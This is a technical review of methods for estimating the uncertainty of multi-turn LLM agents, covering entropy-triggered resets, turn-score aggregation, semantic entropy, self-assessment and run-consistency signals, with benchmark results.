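All three OpenAI models improved by more than their resets could have achieved, and GPT-4o improved by nearly twice that limit. The limit is approximate because the reset counts are rough averages over tasks. Still, the most likely explanation is that something besides the resets differed between the two experiments, such as the model versions or the behaviour of the simulated user. Measuring how much of the gain came from ERGO would require a new run without resets in the same set-up.

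### Restarting without an entropy signal

Even if resets improve performance, that wouldn't show that entropy is a good trigger for them, because restating the task helps by itself. Laban and Hayashi added a final message that repeated everything the user had said, and GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. Repeating the user's earlier messages at every turn instead raised it to 65.3. Neither method uses entropy, and both leave the model's old replies in the conversation.

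*ERGO* compares its entropy trigger with other triggers, using Llama-3.1-8B and 50 questions for each of three tasks. On database queries, entropy-guided resets raised accuracy by 40.0 percentage points, and a reset after every fifth piece raised it by 26.1. But the entropy trigger fired 96 times and the fixed schedule 44, so the extra gain may come from restarting more often. The fixed schedule gained about 40% more per reset, although later resets probably have less left to repair.

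The results on API calls are better evidence for the trigger. The 41 entropy-guided resets gained 0.125, while the fixed schedule gained 0.085 and random resets gained 0.045, and both of those used more resets. The lead over the fixed schedule is two questions in fifty. A cleaner test would use as many resets as ERGO did but place them at random turns.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports an outside test of ERGO on a newer model, GPT-5-mini. It compares ERGO with joining the user's messages together regardless of entropy. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

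| Method | Mathematics | Code | Database | API calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 60.0 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 34.8 |
| ERGO | 80.0 | 43.9 | 12.0 | 43.5–52.2 |
| User's messages joined | 80.0 | 68.4 | 32.0 | 87.0 |

ERGO beat the unchanged conversation on every task, but joining the user's messages did at least as well as ERGO on mathematics and much better on the other tasks. Either the trigger missed conversations that needed a restart, or the rewriting lost details. The test is small, with 19 to 25 questions per task, and nearly all the questions were chosen because the model had usually failed them. It also favours joining, since every question was originally a single prompt. In a conversation where the user says "shorten the second paragraph", the joined messages would not include that paragraph.

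The underlying problem persists in newer models. On all 107 database questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1% when the pieces arrived one by one and 94.4% when it got the full question at once. Training may be a better remedy than a runtime trigger. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer piecemeal questions as they would answer complete ones. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance, so a reset would have little left to recover.

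### Does a spike mark a wrong turn?

*ERGO* never measures whether entropy rises on the turns where the model goes wrong. A direct test would label each turn by whether the model had gone wrong there and compute an AUROC for the rise in entropy. The paper's only check of the signal itself compares it with reply length. In Phi-4, changes in entropy had almost no correlation with changes in reply length (−0.01 by rank, −0.08 linear), so longer replies probably don't cause the spikes. There could still be other harmless causes. For instance, when a user adds a condition, there may be several sensible ways to revise the answer, and entropy could rise even though the model has understood the request.

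A model can also fail without any rise in entropy, because it can misread a request with great confidence. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models get lost because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do it.

Labelling the turns is hard because a question with half its pieces missing often has no right answer yet. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations, replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", replayed the same user messages and scored the new final answer. Replacing every earlier reply raised scores by only 0.027 on average, on a 0-to-1 scale, across 2,973 conversations.

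They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse when given the question in pieces than when given it all at once. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements did not change it. Because they tried about six replacements per conversation, some improvements could have been due to chance, but on a subset with the model Qwen3-14B, the gains were larger than those from replaying the conversation unedited.

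So the harm seems to come from a minority of turns, as it would have to for the timing of a reset to matter. Li and colleagues' method also provides the missing labels, so one could test whether entropy spikes at the replies whose removal helps. Without such a test, the case for ERGO's trigger depends on a small ablation and an overall gain that its resets can't fully explain.

### Entropy along the steps of one answer

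Researchers can also track entropy within a single turn, when a model reasons in steps before it answers. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, sampled five completions after each step of a solution and computed the entropy of their final answers. This measures how much the answers vary, regardless of differences in wording. If the five answers are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15, the entropy is 0.67 nats, and if all five agree, it is zero.

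Zhao called a solution "monotone" if this entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B on 300 GSM8K problems, 68.8% of monotone solutions were correct, compared with 46.8% of the others, a difference of 21.9 points before rounding. The total fall in entropy from start to finish was not significantly related to correctness, partly because some solutions settled quickly on a wrong answer.

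The 21.9-point difference is probably an overestimate for this model and test. Three further samples of 300 problems gave differences of 5.2 to 13.8 points, and the full set of 1,319 gave 11.5. The pilot's overall accuracy was only 63%, while the same model solved about 90% of the full set. Chance can't explain a gap that large in a random sample of 300, so the pilot must have differed in some other way. The pattern did appear elsewhere, with a difference of 33.3 points on a harder collection, MATH-500, and 34.7 points with another model, Mistral-7B.

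Accuracy also fell as the number of rises increased. On the full GSM8K set, it was 93.2% with no rise, 86.4% with one, 72.3% with two and 63.9% with three or more. Longer solutions have more opportunities for a rise, but in the pilot the association remained after Zhao controlled for length. Among pilot solutions with at least one rise, the size of the largest was almost uncorrelated with correctness (rank correlation −0.02). ERGO acts only on the size of a rise. Zhao measured a different kind of entropy, so this result doesn't refute ERGO, but it is a reason to test whether counting small rises works better than looking for a single large one.

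The signal is a weak detector, with an AUROC of 0.591 for the monotone label in the pilot. It used about 1,500 tokens per problem to pick out the 73.7% of problems whose solutions were monotone, and accuracy on those problems was 68.8%. Sampling three complete solutions per problem and keeping the same share of problems, those with the most agreement, used only 831 tokens per problem and gave slightly higher accuracy (70.6%).

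Zhao also converted the token probabilities of each step into a confidence score and found that its calibration got worse at later steps. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. The score was between 0.80 and 0.82 for every problem at the first step, and its average barely changed afterwards, so ECE mostly measured how far the success rate was below the score. At most 42 of the 300 solutions had an eighth step, and those were probably the harder problems, so the rise in ECE need not mean that the model becomes more overconfident as it reasons.

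### Confidence as clues accumulate

In a conversation where each turn adds useful information, a good confidence score should go up as the answers get better. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested this with guessing games and quiz questions that a model can answer at every turn. In one game, the model has to name a city. The first clue is that the city is in Asia, then that it is inland, then that the climate is tropical, and so on until only Bogor in Indonesia fits.

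Two measures assess confidence over the course of a conversation. The first is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy at each stage of the conversation, averaged over the stages. Like expected calibration error (ECE), it does not measure whether confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The second, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of turns in which confidence rose from the earlier turn to the later one, minus the share in which it fell, averaged over conversations. For example, confidences of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 form six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67.

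Most methods did badly on the first measure, with stated confidence and P(True) typically 40 to 80 points away from actual accuracy. The researchers proposed asking the model instead whether the clues so far are *sufficient* to make the answer the only possible one. In the city game, Llama-3.1-70B's probability for "yes" was within 5 points of its accuracy on average, with a τ of 0.82, while its P(True) was off by 80 points, with a τ of 0.03. The improvement was uneven, and for Qwen2.5-72B in a game of twenty questions, the new method was still off by 46 points.

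Confidence might also rise simply because the conversation is longer. To check, Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced the latest clue with an empty exchange that only confirmed the hint was valid. Qwen2.5-72B's P(True) in the city game still rose from 52% to 67%. The sufficiency score distinguished real clues from empty exchanges better for Llama-3.1-70B, falling from 14% to 3% after the empty exchange and rising to 28% after a real clue. For Qwen2.5-72B, it fell from 65% to about 52% in both cases. Across 40 combinations of model, game and method, real clues changed confidence significantly in 27 and empty exchanges did so in 18. The study did not test token entropy, but an operator could use the same check to see how much of a turn-to-turn change in entropy comes from the extra turn alone.

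In another of their comparisons, the models received all the clues in one summary instead of turn by turn. Accuracy hardly changed, but confidence often did. Qwen2.5-7B's sufficiency score in twenty questions, for example, dropped from 63% to 13%. ERGO's rewriting at a reset changes the format in a similar way. If entropy reacts as confidence did, the first value after a reset isn't comparable with the last one before it, and the monitor should start its comparisons afresh.

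### Confidence under persuasion

Users can also push a model away from a correct answer. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B factual questions, then sent a message meant to talk it out of its answer. They measured confidence as 1 divided by the reply's perplexity. On TriviaQA, expected calibration error rose from 0.064 at the first turn to 0.264 at the second, because the model was much more confident than its accuracy justified. On two other question sets, the error rose by 0.14 and 0.10.

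The direction of the change was also misleading. On average, 23.7% of the conversations in which confidence *increased* went from a right answer to a wrong one. Entropy usually falls when this score rises, so a monitor that flags only rising entropy would probably miss most of the cases in which the model gave in this way.

One remedy for the overconfidence is a small network trained to predict the model's actual success rate at each turn from its internal states. It cut second-turn expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA to 0.023. The Brier score over all turns improved much less, from 0.222 to 0.200, so the network probably did more to correct the overconfidence than to separate right answers from wrong ones.

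## Reducing many turns to one score for the run

Comparing a turn with the one before may show where a run went wrong. To decide whether to accept the finished booking or refund, an operator needs one score for the whole run. Oh and colleagues derive one from the chain rule for entropy, which lets the uncertainties of successive events add up:

U(run) = U(request) + sum over turns of [U(output) + U(reply)]

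Here U is entropy or negative log-probability, the output is what the agent writes in a turn, and the reply is what the user or a tool sends back. Each term is conditional on everything before it.

Most methods keep only the agent's outputs, because the probabilities behind a user's message or a database's answer aren't available. The agent's own model estimates them poorly. When Oh and colleagues had it score a simulated user's messages, its values differed markedly from those of the model that wrote them. An *aggregator* is the rule that then reduces the list of turn scores to one number.

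### Common aggregators and what they assume

In an invented example, two runs have four turns each. Run A's confidence scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, and run B's are 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8.

| Aggregator | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| First turn | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Last turn | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Early turns weighted more (4, 3, 2, 1) | 0.82 | 0.76 |
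| Late turns weighted more (1, 2, 3, 4) | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The minimum and the late weights favour run B, and the other rules favour run A. Each rule fits a different idea of how runs fail. The minimum makes sense if one bad turn ruins the run, the first turn if the agent's reading of the request determines the outcome, and the last turn if the final message reflects all the earlier turns.

Oh and colleagues tested mean entropy on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. For GPT-4.1, mean entropy predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.580 on retail tasks and 0.611 on telecom tasks. For Kimi-K2.5, the figures were 0.468 and 0.664, but the telecom figure is based on about four failures in 114 tasks.

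They also plotted average uncertainty over the course of successful and failed runs. The two groups barely differed, and on telecom tasks uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of the failed runs. Oh and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which doesn't account for the kind of action in each turn. Suppose a customer hasn't said whether price or travel time matters more. An agent that picks a flight without asking may have low entropy throughout. An agent that stops to ask may have higher entropy, because it could ask several sensible questions, yet be more likely to book the right flight.

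The proposed remedy would let some turns lower the total. A turn that seeks information and has well-grounded content would subtract an estimate of how much the reply reveals about the request. All other turns would add to the total as before. This requires a classifier for turns and a way to estimate mutual information between pieces of text, which is notoriously hard.

### Why reliable turn scores don't give a reliable run score

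Suppose a run has twenty turns, each of them right with probability 0.95, and succeeds only if all twenty are right. A monitor that gives every turn a score of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated turn by turn. If errors are independent, the run succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If errors always occur together, because one misreading spoils every turn, it succeeds with probability 0.95. If no run ever contains more than one error, it never succeeds, because the twenty 5% chances of an error add up to 100%. The monitor's scores are the same in all three cases. Their product, 0.36, is correct only in the first case, and their mean, 0.95, is correct only in the second.

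Lin and colleagues give the general version. For two turns with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each of two turns succeeds half the time, the product of their probabilities is 0.25. The true probability that both succeed is 0.5 if they always succeed or fail together (correlation ρ = 1), and 0 if exactly one of them succeeds in every run (ρ = −1).

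One product is always correct for longer runs: multiply the chances that each turn succeeds *given that every earlier turn did*. If p is a turn's ordinary success rate, R is the share of runs without an error so far, and ρ is the correlation between the turn's success and a clean record up to that point, then

success rate after a clean record − p = ρ √(p(1 − p)) √((1 − R) / R)

The gap widens as clean runs become rarer. With p = 0.95 and ρ = 0.1, it is 0.007 when 90% of runs are still clean and 0.022 when half are. A gap of 0.022 matters over many turns, because raising the success rate from 0.95 to 0.972 on each of twenty turns would raise the run's chance of success from 0.36 to about 0.57. Lin and colleagues also derive a bound on the total error of the simple product. In a typical twenty-turn case, the bound exceeds 1 once correlations reach about 0.13, which makes it useless.

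They measured the correlation on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks through text commands. It was positive for both models tested, and the product of the turns' success rates was too low at every length beyond a few steps. So if the product of an agent's own confidence scores is too high, positive correlation can't be the reason, and the scores themselves are probably overconfident.

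All of this assumes that one failed turn ruins the run, but an agent can notice a failed tool call and try again. A turn could instead count as successful if the task can still be completed after it. The run's success rate would then, by definition, be the product of each turn's success rate given that all earlier turns succeeded, but nobody could observe during the run whether a turn had succeeded. An operator who wants a calibrated run score is better off fitting it directly to the outcomes of past runs, if there are enough of them.

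### Weighting turns by how far the agent has strayed

Some methods try to work out which turns matter. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, use a weighted root mean square:

U(run) = √((1/N) × sum of (Wᵢ × Uᵢ)²)

N is the number of turns. Uᵢ is the average negative log-probability per token in turn i, which the paper calls normalised entropy. Squaring gives the most uncertain turns more influence than they have in a mean. The weight Wᵢ depends on two text distances, one between the question and the agent's work so far, and the other between the latest action and its result.

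In an example from the SAUP paper, a user asks whether camera footage of a neighbour entering her garage would be admissible in court. The agent looks up "surveillance", finds a definition about intelligence and crime prevention, and concludes that the footage would be admissible, without considering privacy law or the rules of evidence. The weights should rise as the agent drifts away from the question, even if it writes each step confidently. The full version of SAUP converts the distances into weights with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers an unseen state from a series of measurements. The states are "on course", "somewhat off" and "far off", and people have to label example runs to train the model.

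The tests used an agent that could search Wikipedia or the web, with three models and three question-answering sets. The table shows the average AUROC over the nine combinations.

| Run score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Final turn only | 0.626 |
| Mean over turns | 0.653 |
| Root mean square, equal weights | 0.668 |
| Root mean square, later turns weighted more | 0.687 |
| Root mean square, weighted by distance | 0.726 |
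| Root mean square, weighted by the hidden Markov model | 0.735 |

Including the earlier turns helped, but the largest improvement came from the distances, which contain no information about the model's probabilities. The distances might do nearly as well without any token probabilities, and this would be easy to test. The hidden Markov model added only 0.009 to the average, a small gain for the work of labelling runs by hand.

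### Uncertainty inherited from earlier choices

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of a turn's uncertainty comes from choices the agent has already made. Suppose an agent looking for a file is equally likely to start in the home directory or the system directory. Once it has picked one, its next command may be almost certain, so the entropy of that turn is low. But the command would have been different if it had picked the other directory. UProp adds this *inherited* uncertainty to the turn's own. In theory, the inherited uncertainty is the mutual information between the current decision and the earlier ones, which measures how much knowing the earlier decisions narrows down the current one.

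Computing the inherited part of the uncertainty exactly would mean exploring every possible run. UProp instead samples ten candidate decisions at each turn, continues with one of them until the run ends, and repeats the procedure ten times. It then estimates the inherited part from how much the candidates at earlier turns differed from the chosen one.

This estimate is cruder than the theory behind it. The probabilities of the current decision cancel out of the final formula, so the result reflects how undecided the agent was earlier, not how much that indecision affects the current turn. With ten samples, the formula also adds a positive term for every earlier turn. Duan and colleagues observe that inherited uncertainty dominates after the first few turns, but the formula would tend to produce this pattern even if later decisions hardly depended on earlier ones. Because UProp in effect counts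 early indecision again at each later turn, its total is not the entropy of the run in Oh and colleagues' sense, though it could still be a useful score.

The measured gain is modest. On AgentBench-OS, where an agent carries out tasks on a Linux machine, mean AUROC over five models was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for averaging entropy over the turns. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part lowered AUROC on AgentBench-OS by about 5 points, to 0.718. That is worse than the plain average of entropy, so the 2-point gain over that average is a fairer estimate of the benefit.

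To measure uncertainty, UProp also needs an environment that the agent can run through ten times. This isn't practical for an agent that books real flights, because each run would make another booking.

### The same turn scores can point either way

Bouchard and Chauhan compared four aggregators, which use the first, mean, minimum or last turn score as the score for the run. They tested five models on four sets of tool-use tasks: the multi-turn part of BFCL, and retail, airline and telecom requests from τ²-bench. They scored each turn by sequence probability, sequence probability corrected for length, and a confidence score based on the entropy of the top five tokens. AUROC was below 0.5 in 91 of the 240 combinations of model, task set, turn score and aggregator.

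The next table shows the results for the entropy-based score averaged over turns. An asterisk marks results with fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures.

| Model | BFCL | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.41* | 0.38* |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.50* | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.70 | 0.49* | 0.18* | 0.54* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.36* | 0.35 |
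| MiniMax-M3 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.24* | 0.43 |

Average entropy was a fair signal on BFCL for four of the five models, but on airline tasks it was no better than chance for any of them.

The most striking difference was in sequence probability for Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, where AUROC was 0.725 with the mean over turns and 0.228 with the first turn alone. Giving early turns more weight in the mean raised AUROC to 0.79, even though the first turn alone tended to rank failed runs above successful ones. Correcting for length lowered the plain mean's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.34, so much of the apparent signal probably came from successful runs having shorter turns rather than from the model's confidence in what it wrote.

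Across the fifteen combinations of model and τ²-bench domain, the best single rule was the sequence probability of the last turn, with an average AUROC of 0.53. Picking the best rule for each combination after seeing the results would have given only 0.62. Weighting turns in the style of SAUP didn't help either, as the best variant averaged 0.434, compared with 0.426 for equal weights. This was not a faithful test of SAUP, because the recorded runs had no separate reasoning text and nobody had labelled their states by hand.

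The count of 91 sounds worse than it is. If the scores contained no information at all, about half of the 240 results would fall below 0.5. The 95% intervals are also wide, typically ±0.10 where there were at least 20 successes and 20 failures, and ±0.17 elsewhere. Only 21 intervals lie entirely below 0.5, and 15 of those are on telecom tasks. Most of the low results are thus consistent with a useless score, and a minority show a reversed one. The scores also leave out the reasoning, where entropy might behave differently. (Agreement across samples and the models' assessments of their own runs did better on average in the same study.)

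A reversed score is more harmful than a useless one. Suppose 60 of 100 runs succeed, and a monitor holds back the 50 with the lowest confidence for review. If 35 of those 50 are successes, only 25 of the 50 runs that go through are correct. That is 50% accuracy, whereas holding back runs at random would have kept it at about 60%. The reviewers also spend most of their time on runs that were fine.

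An operator could correct a reversed score by flipping its sign, but only if the reversal is consistent. For GPT-4o-mini, the minimum of the length-corrected sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. Flipping the sign would raise the telecom AUROC to 0.76 but lower the retail AUROC to 0.28. The cause of the reversal isn't clear. One possibility is that successful telecom runs take more turns, which would give their minimum more chances to be low.

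*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lower AUROC, 0.205, for sequence probability with Qwen3.5-27B on airline tasks. At that value, a failed run would score higher than a successful one about four times out of five, although the paper describes the result as close to random guessing. In the paper's main experiment, on τ²-bench, sequence probability with the same model had an AUROC of 0.547, so the reversal depended on some detail of the test, perhaps the choice of tasks.

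### Failures that lie between turns

An agent that runs the same failing command five times may be confident each time, because it can copy the command from its earlier turns, which would tend to keep entropy low. The repetition is the sign of trouble, and no aggregator can detect it from the entropies alone.

Ma and colleagues identified the riskiest step in each failed run and found these steps throughout the runs, not just near the final answer. The steps had average scores of 0.981 for repetition and 0.883 for stagnation. Conflicts with feedback and attempts at correction were also frequent. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show whether successful runs repeat themselves less.

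Their method, RUPA, treats the run as a network of related events:

1. Give each event an initial uncertainty. For the agent's outputs this is entropy, and for replies it depends on signs of trouble such as errors and empty results.
2. Connect the current turn to recent events that it repeats, continues or responds to.
3. Average the stored risk of the connected events, with more weight for recent ones and for relations such as repetition.
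4. Add a decaying average of past risk and the turn's own uncertainty, and store the result for later turns.

Suppose an agent confidently retries a command that failed three events earlier. The failed attempt has a stored risk of 0.8, and the event just before the retry has a stored risk of 0.2. RUPA gives repetition a strength of 0.95 and succession a strength of 0.35, and multiplies the weight by 0.8 for each further event back. If we ignore the learned weight for each relation and the term for drift from the task, the average in the third step is 0.58. If both relations had equal strength, it would be 0.43.

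Ma and colleagues tested six open models on τ²-bench, command-line tasks and general assistant questions. Mean AUROC was 0.64 for entropy, 0.66 for UProp, 0.67 for SAUP and 0.71 for RUPA. RUPA had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers also tested RUPA on unfinished runs.

One test of whether the network adds anything to entropy compared MiniMax-M2.7's runs on the assistant questions within groups of similar entropy. Among the runs with the lowest entropy, RUPA still separated successes from failures with an AUROC of about 0.85. Entropy itself necessarily scored about 0.5, because it was nearly the same for all of these runs.

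The relations seem to matter, at least for this model. Connecting events at random lowered its mean AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, about the same as removing the network (0.678). But the choice of model made a much larger difference than the choice of method. The AUROC of plain entropy ranged from 0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.81 for Gemma 4 31B, and RUPA raised GPT-OSS-120B's score only to 0.58.

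## The other confidence signals that entropy is combined with

If an agent refunds the wrong customer and every token of the call is highly probable, neither entropy nor any other token-probability score will flag the error. Another signal is worth adding to entropy if it catches such errors. The main candidates are the model's judgement of its own work, agreement between repeated attempts, patterns in the agent's behaviour, and a second model's probabilities.

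### Asking the model to judge its own work

Bouchard and Chauhan gave each model the transcript of its own run up to the final action, together with the available tools and any rules for the task. They asked the model whether the run had succeeded and how likely its answer was to be right. If the model replies "Yes, 0.8", its *stated confidence* is 0.8, and if it replies "No, 0.8", its stated confidence is 0.2. For *P(True)*, the model labels the same transcript "True" or "False", and the score is the probability of the token "True". Each method takes one extra call to the model.

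Self-assessment can catch errors that entropy misses, because the model processes the whole run again, including the tool results. For example, it may detect that a refund went to the wrong customer. But if the model misinterpreted the request during the run, it may make the same mistake when assessing its work.

The results depended heavily on the tasks. Averaged over five models, the AUROC of P(True) was 0.79 on the multi-turn part of BFCL, 0.69 on telecom requests, 0.65 on retail and 0.44 on airline. Two models that each solved 74% of the airline tasks had AUROCs of 0.36 and 0.66, but each failed only 13 tasks, so some of this gap could be chance. Calibration also varied widely, with an ECE between 0.05 and 0.56.

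The probability a model assigns to an answer seems to be a better confidence signal than a number it writes. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B judge other agents' actions both by writing a confidence from 0 to 100 and through the probability of "YES" when asked whether the action was correct. Using the probability raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets and by 0.02 on the sixth. Both methods used the same model, so the gain can't come from a more capable judge. If a model writes "95" after most actions, those actions are tied, but their probabilities of "YES" may still differ.

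### Semantic entropy: grouping answers by meaning

Agreement across samples is simple to compute when answers are short. If seven of ten attempts give the same number, agreement is 0.7. With longer answers, a comparison of the exact text would treat "1932" and "It opened in 1932" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
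2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller model trained for this.
3. Compute the share of answers in each group.
4. Take the entropy of those shares.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked what year a bridge opened. Six answers mean 1932, three mean 1930 and one means 1923. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

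The entropy over meanings would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing. If all ten were worded differently, the entropy over exact texts would be 2.30 nats, even if they all gave the same year.

The grouping can also go wrong when one answer is more specific than another. "It opened in March 1932" entails "It opened in 1932", but the second doesn't entail the first, so a strict test separates them even though both may be correct.

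The main drawback of semantic entropy is the computation it takes. Farquhar and colleagues, who published a well-known version in 2024, used ten answers per question, which form 45 pairs to compare. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) reached the same AUROC with 59% as many samples. Their estimator allows for meanings that haven't appeared yet, and it can stop sampling early on easy questions. It also uses the probability of each answer. If one answer has a probability of 0.9, its meaning has a probability of at least 0.9, so the semantic entropy can't be very high even if no other answer has been sampled.

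Ciosek and colleagues report that their estimator is useful with just one sample, when a plain count would give every question an entropy of zero. With one sample, only the answer's probability can distinguish one question from another, so the method is close to a rescaled sequence probability. Unlike the plain count, the method needs log-probabilities.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect answers that a model makes up more or less at random, which tend to change from one sample to the next. It can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as an outdated baggage allowance.

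### Comparing repeated runs

An agent's final message may reveal little about what it did, so Bouchard and Chauhan also compared actions. They repeated each run three times at temperature 0.7 and measured agreement with the original. One of their scores, *action-set consistency*, divides the number of action types that two runs share by the number that appear in either. Suppose the agent looks up a customer, looks up an order and issues a refund in the original run, but makes the same two lookups and issues an exchange in a repeat. The runs share two of four action types, so the score is 0.5. The score doesn't take arguments into account, so refunds of $20 and $200 count as full agreement.

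Another score uses a separate language model to judge whether two transcripts reached the same outcome. When checked against the final database state, 88% of the judge's "same outcome" verdicts were correct, and the judge found 93% of the matching pairs. The score still failed where most runs were wrong. GPT-4o-mini solved only 11% of the telecom tasks, so most comparisons were between two failed runs, and AUROC was 0.34.

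The table compares the families of signals over 20 combinations of model and task set. Each family's figure is the average of its best results, one from each combination.

| Family | Scores to choose from | Extra work per task | Mean of best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | at least 12 | none | 0.628 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | one call | 0.691 |
| Agreement of actions | 4 | three runs | 0.705 |
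| Agreement of final messages | 1 | three runs, small comparison model | 0.603 |
| Agreement of outcomes, by a judge | 1 | three runs, three judge calls | 0.686 |

Picking the best score after seeing the results favours families with more scores to choose from. Token probabilities had the most scores and still did worse than everything except agreement of final messages. Action agreement's lead over self-assessment is too small to mean much, because action agreement had four scores to pick from and self-assessment had two. The judge's figure was not picked this way. P(True) alone averaged 0.64, so the judge was probably the better single signal for an operator who can repeat the run.

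Many operators can't repeat whole runs, because each repeat would carry out the run's real actions again, and the runs can't be compared until all of them have finished. Resampling only the next action would avoid both problems. Bouchard and Chauhan tested this with the transcript held fixed, though their aim was to check whether the results depended on resampling the simulated user along with the agent. With GPT-4o-mini on airline tasks, AUROC was at most 0.588. Much of the useful disagreement seems to appear only as runs diverge over several turns.

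### Are consistent agents more often right?

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested this with 8,000 runs. Four models each made ten attempts at each of 200 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one text. The agents could search for documents, retrieve one or give a final answer. Mehta called a question consistent if its ten runs contained at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they contained four or more.

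| Model | Correct, consistent questions | Correct, inconsistent questions | AUROC of best consistency measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |

The AUROC is for predicting whether the most common answer is wrong. Mehta reports the best measure for each model, so the figures slightly overstate predictive performance.

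Difficulty explains much of the gap, because hard questions cause both varied behaviour and wrong answers. After Mehta controlled for how often all four models answered a question correctly, the link remained fairly strong for Gemini (a correlation of −0.49 between the number of sequences and correctness), was weak for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each) and disappeared for Claude (0.01). A signal that reveals difficulty is still useful to an operator who only wants to know which tasks to check, because they don't know in advance which tasks are hard.

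On 100 of the questions, with five runs each, consistency also beat stated confidence for all three models tested. For Claude, the AUROC was 0.65 for consistency and 0.52 for stated confidence; for GPT-5 it was 0.73 and 0.55, and for Llama 0.74 and 0.48. Combining the two signals was slightly worse than consistency alone, so adding a second signal doesn't always help.

Each model gave consistent but wrong answers to between 5.5% and 10% of questions. These made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's, so checking for agreement would miss most of Claude's mistakes. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were actually correct, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul".

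Repeated errors also limit how much majority voting helps. Taking the most common of three answers raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for Llama, Claude and GPT-5, to 87–88%, but left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered. For Gemini, the gain was only about 1 point.

### Repetition, errors and run length

Monitoring software can also look for signs of trouble within a single run, such as repeated commands, error messages from tools or an unusually large number of turns. Checking for these signs takes very little computation and doesn't require log-probabilities. It can also identify an agent that is stuck but confident, which entropy may miss.

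The evidence for these other signals is limited. Ma and colleagues' figures on repetition cover only failed runs. Repetition can also be sensible, as when an agent edits code and reruns the same tests, so a monitor should check whether anything relevant changed between attempts.

Run length has some predictive value. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, Zhao and colleagues found that length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.61. Error messages miss some wrong steps, because a command can run normally and still do the wrong thing, such as counting the wrong files. In a set of recorded runs with shell commands, half of the wrong steps produced normal-looking output and no error text.

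### Which leading models still provide log-probabilities

Calculating per-turn entropy requires the probabilities of several possible tokens at each position, and leading providers have largely stopped supplying them. The table shows the situation in the second half of 2026.

| Model | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning turned off |
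| Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | not available |
| Gemini 3 models | not available, according to a reply on Google's forum |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | available, according to a user |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers models up to GPT-6.1, instructs developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless reasoning is off. Developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and with the other three models they have to choose between reasoning and log-probabilities. The name of one log-probability setting, "message.output_text.logprobs", suggests that it covers messages but perhaps not tool calls. A possible workaround is to have the agent write its tool calls as ordinary text, as Bouchard and Chauhan did in their experiments.

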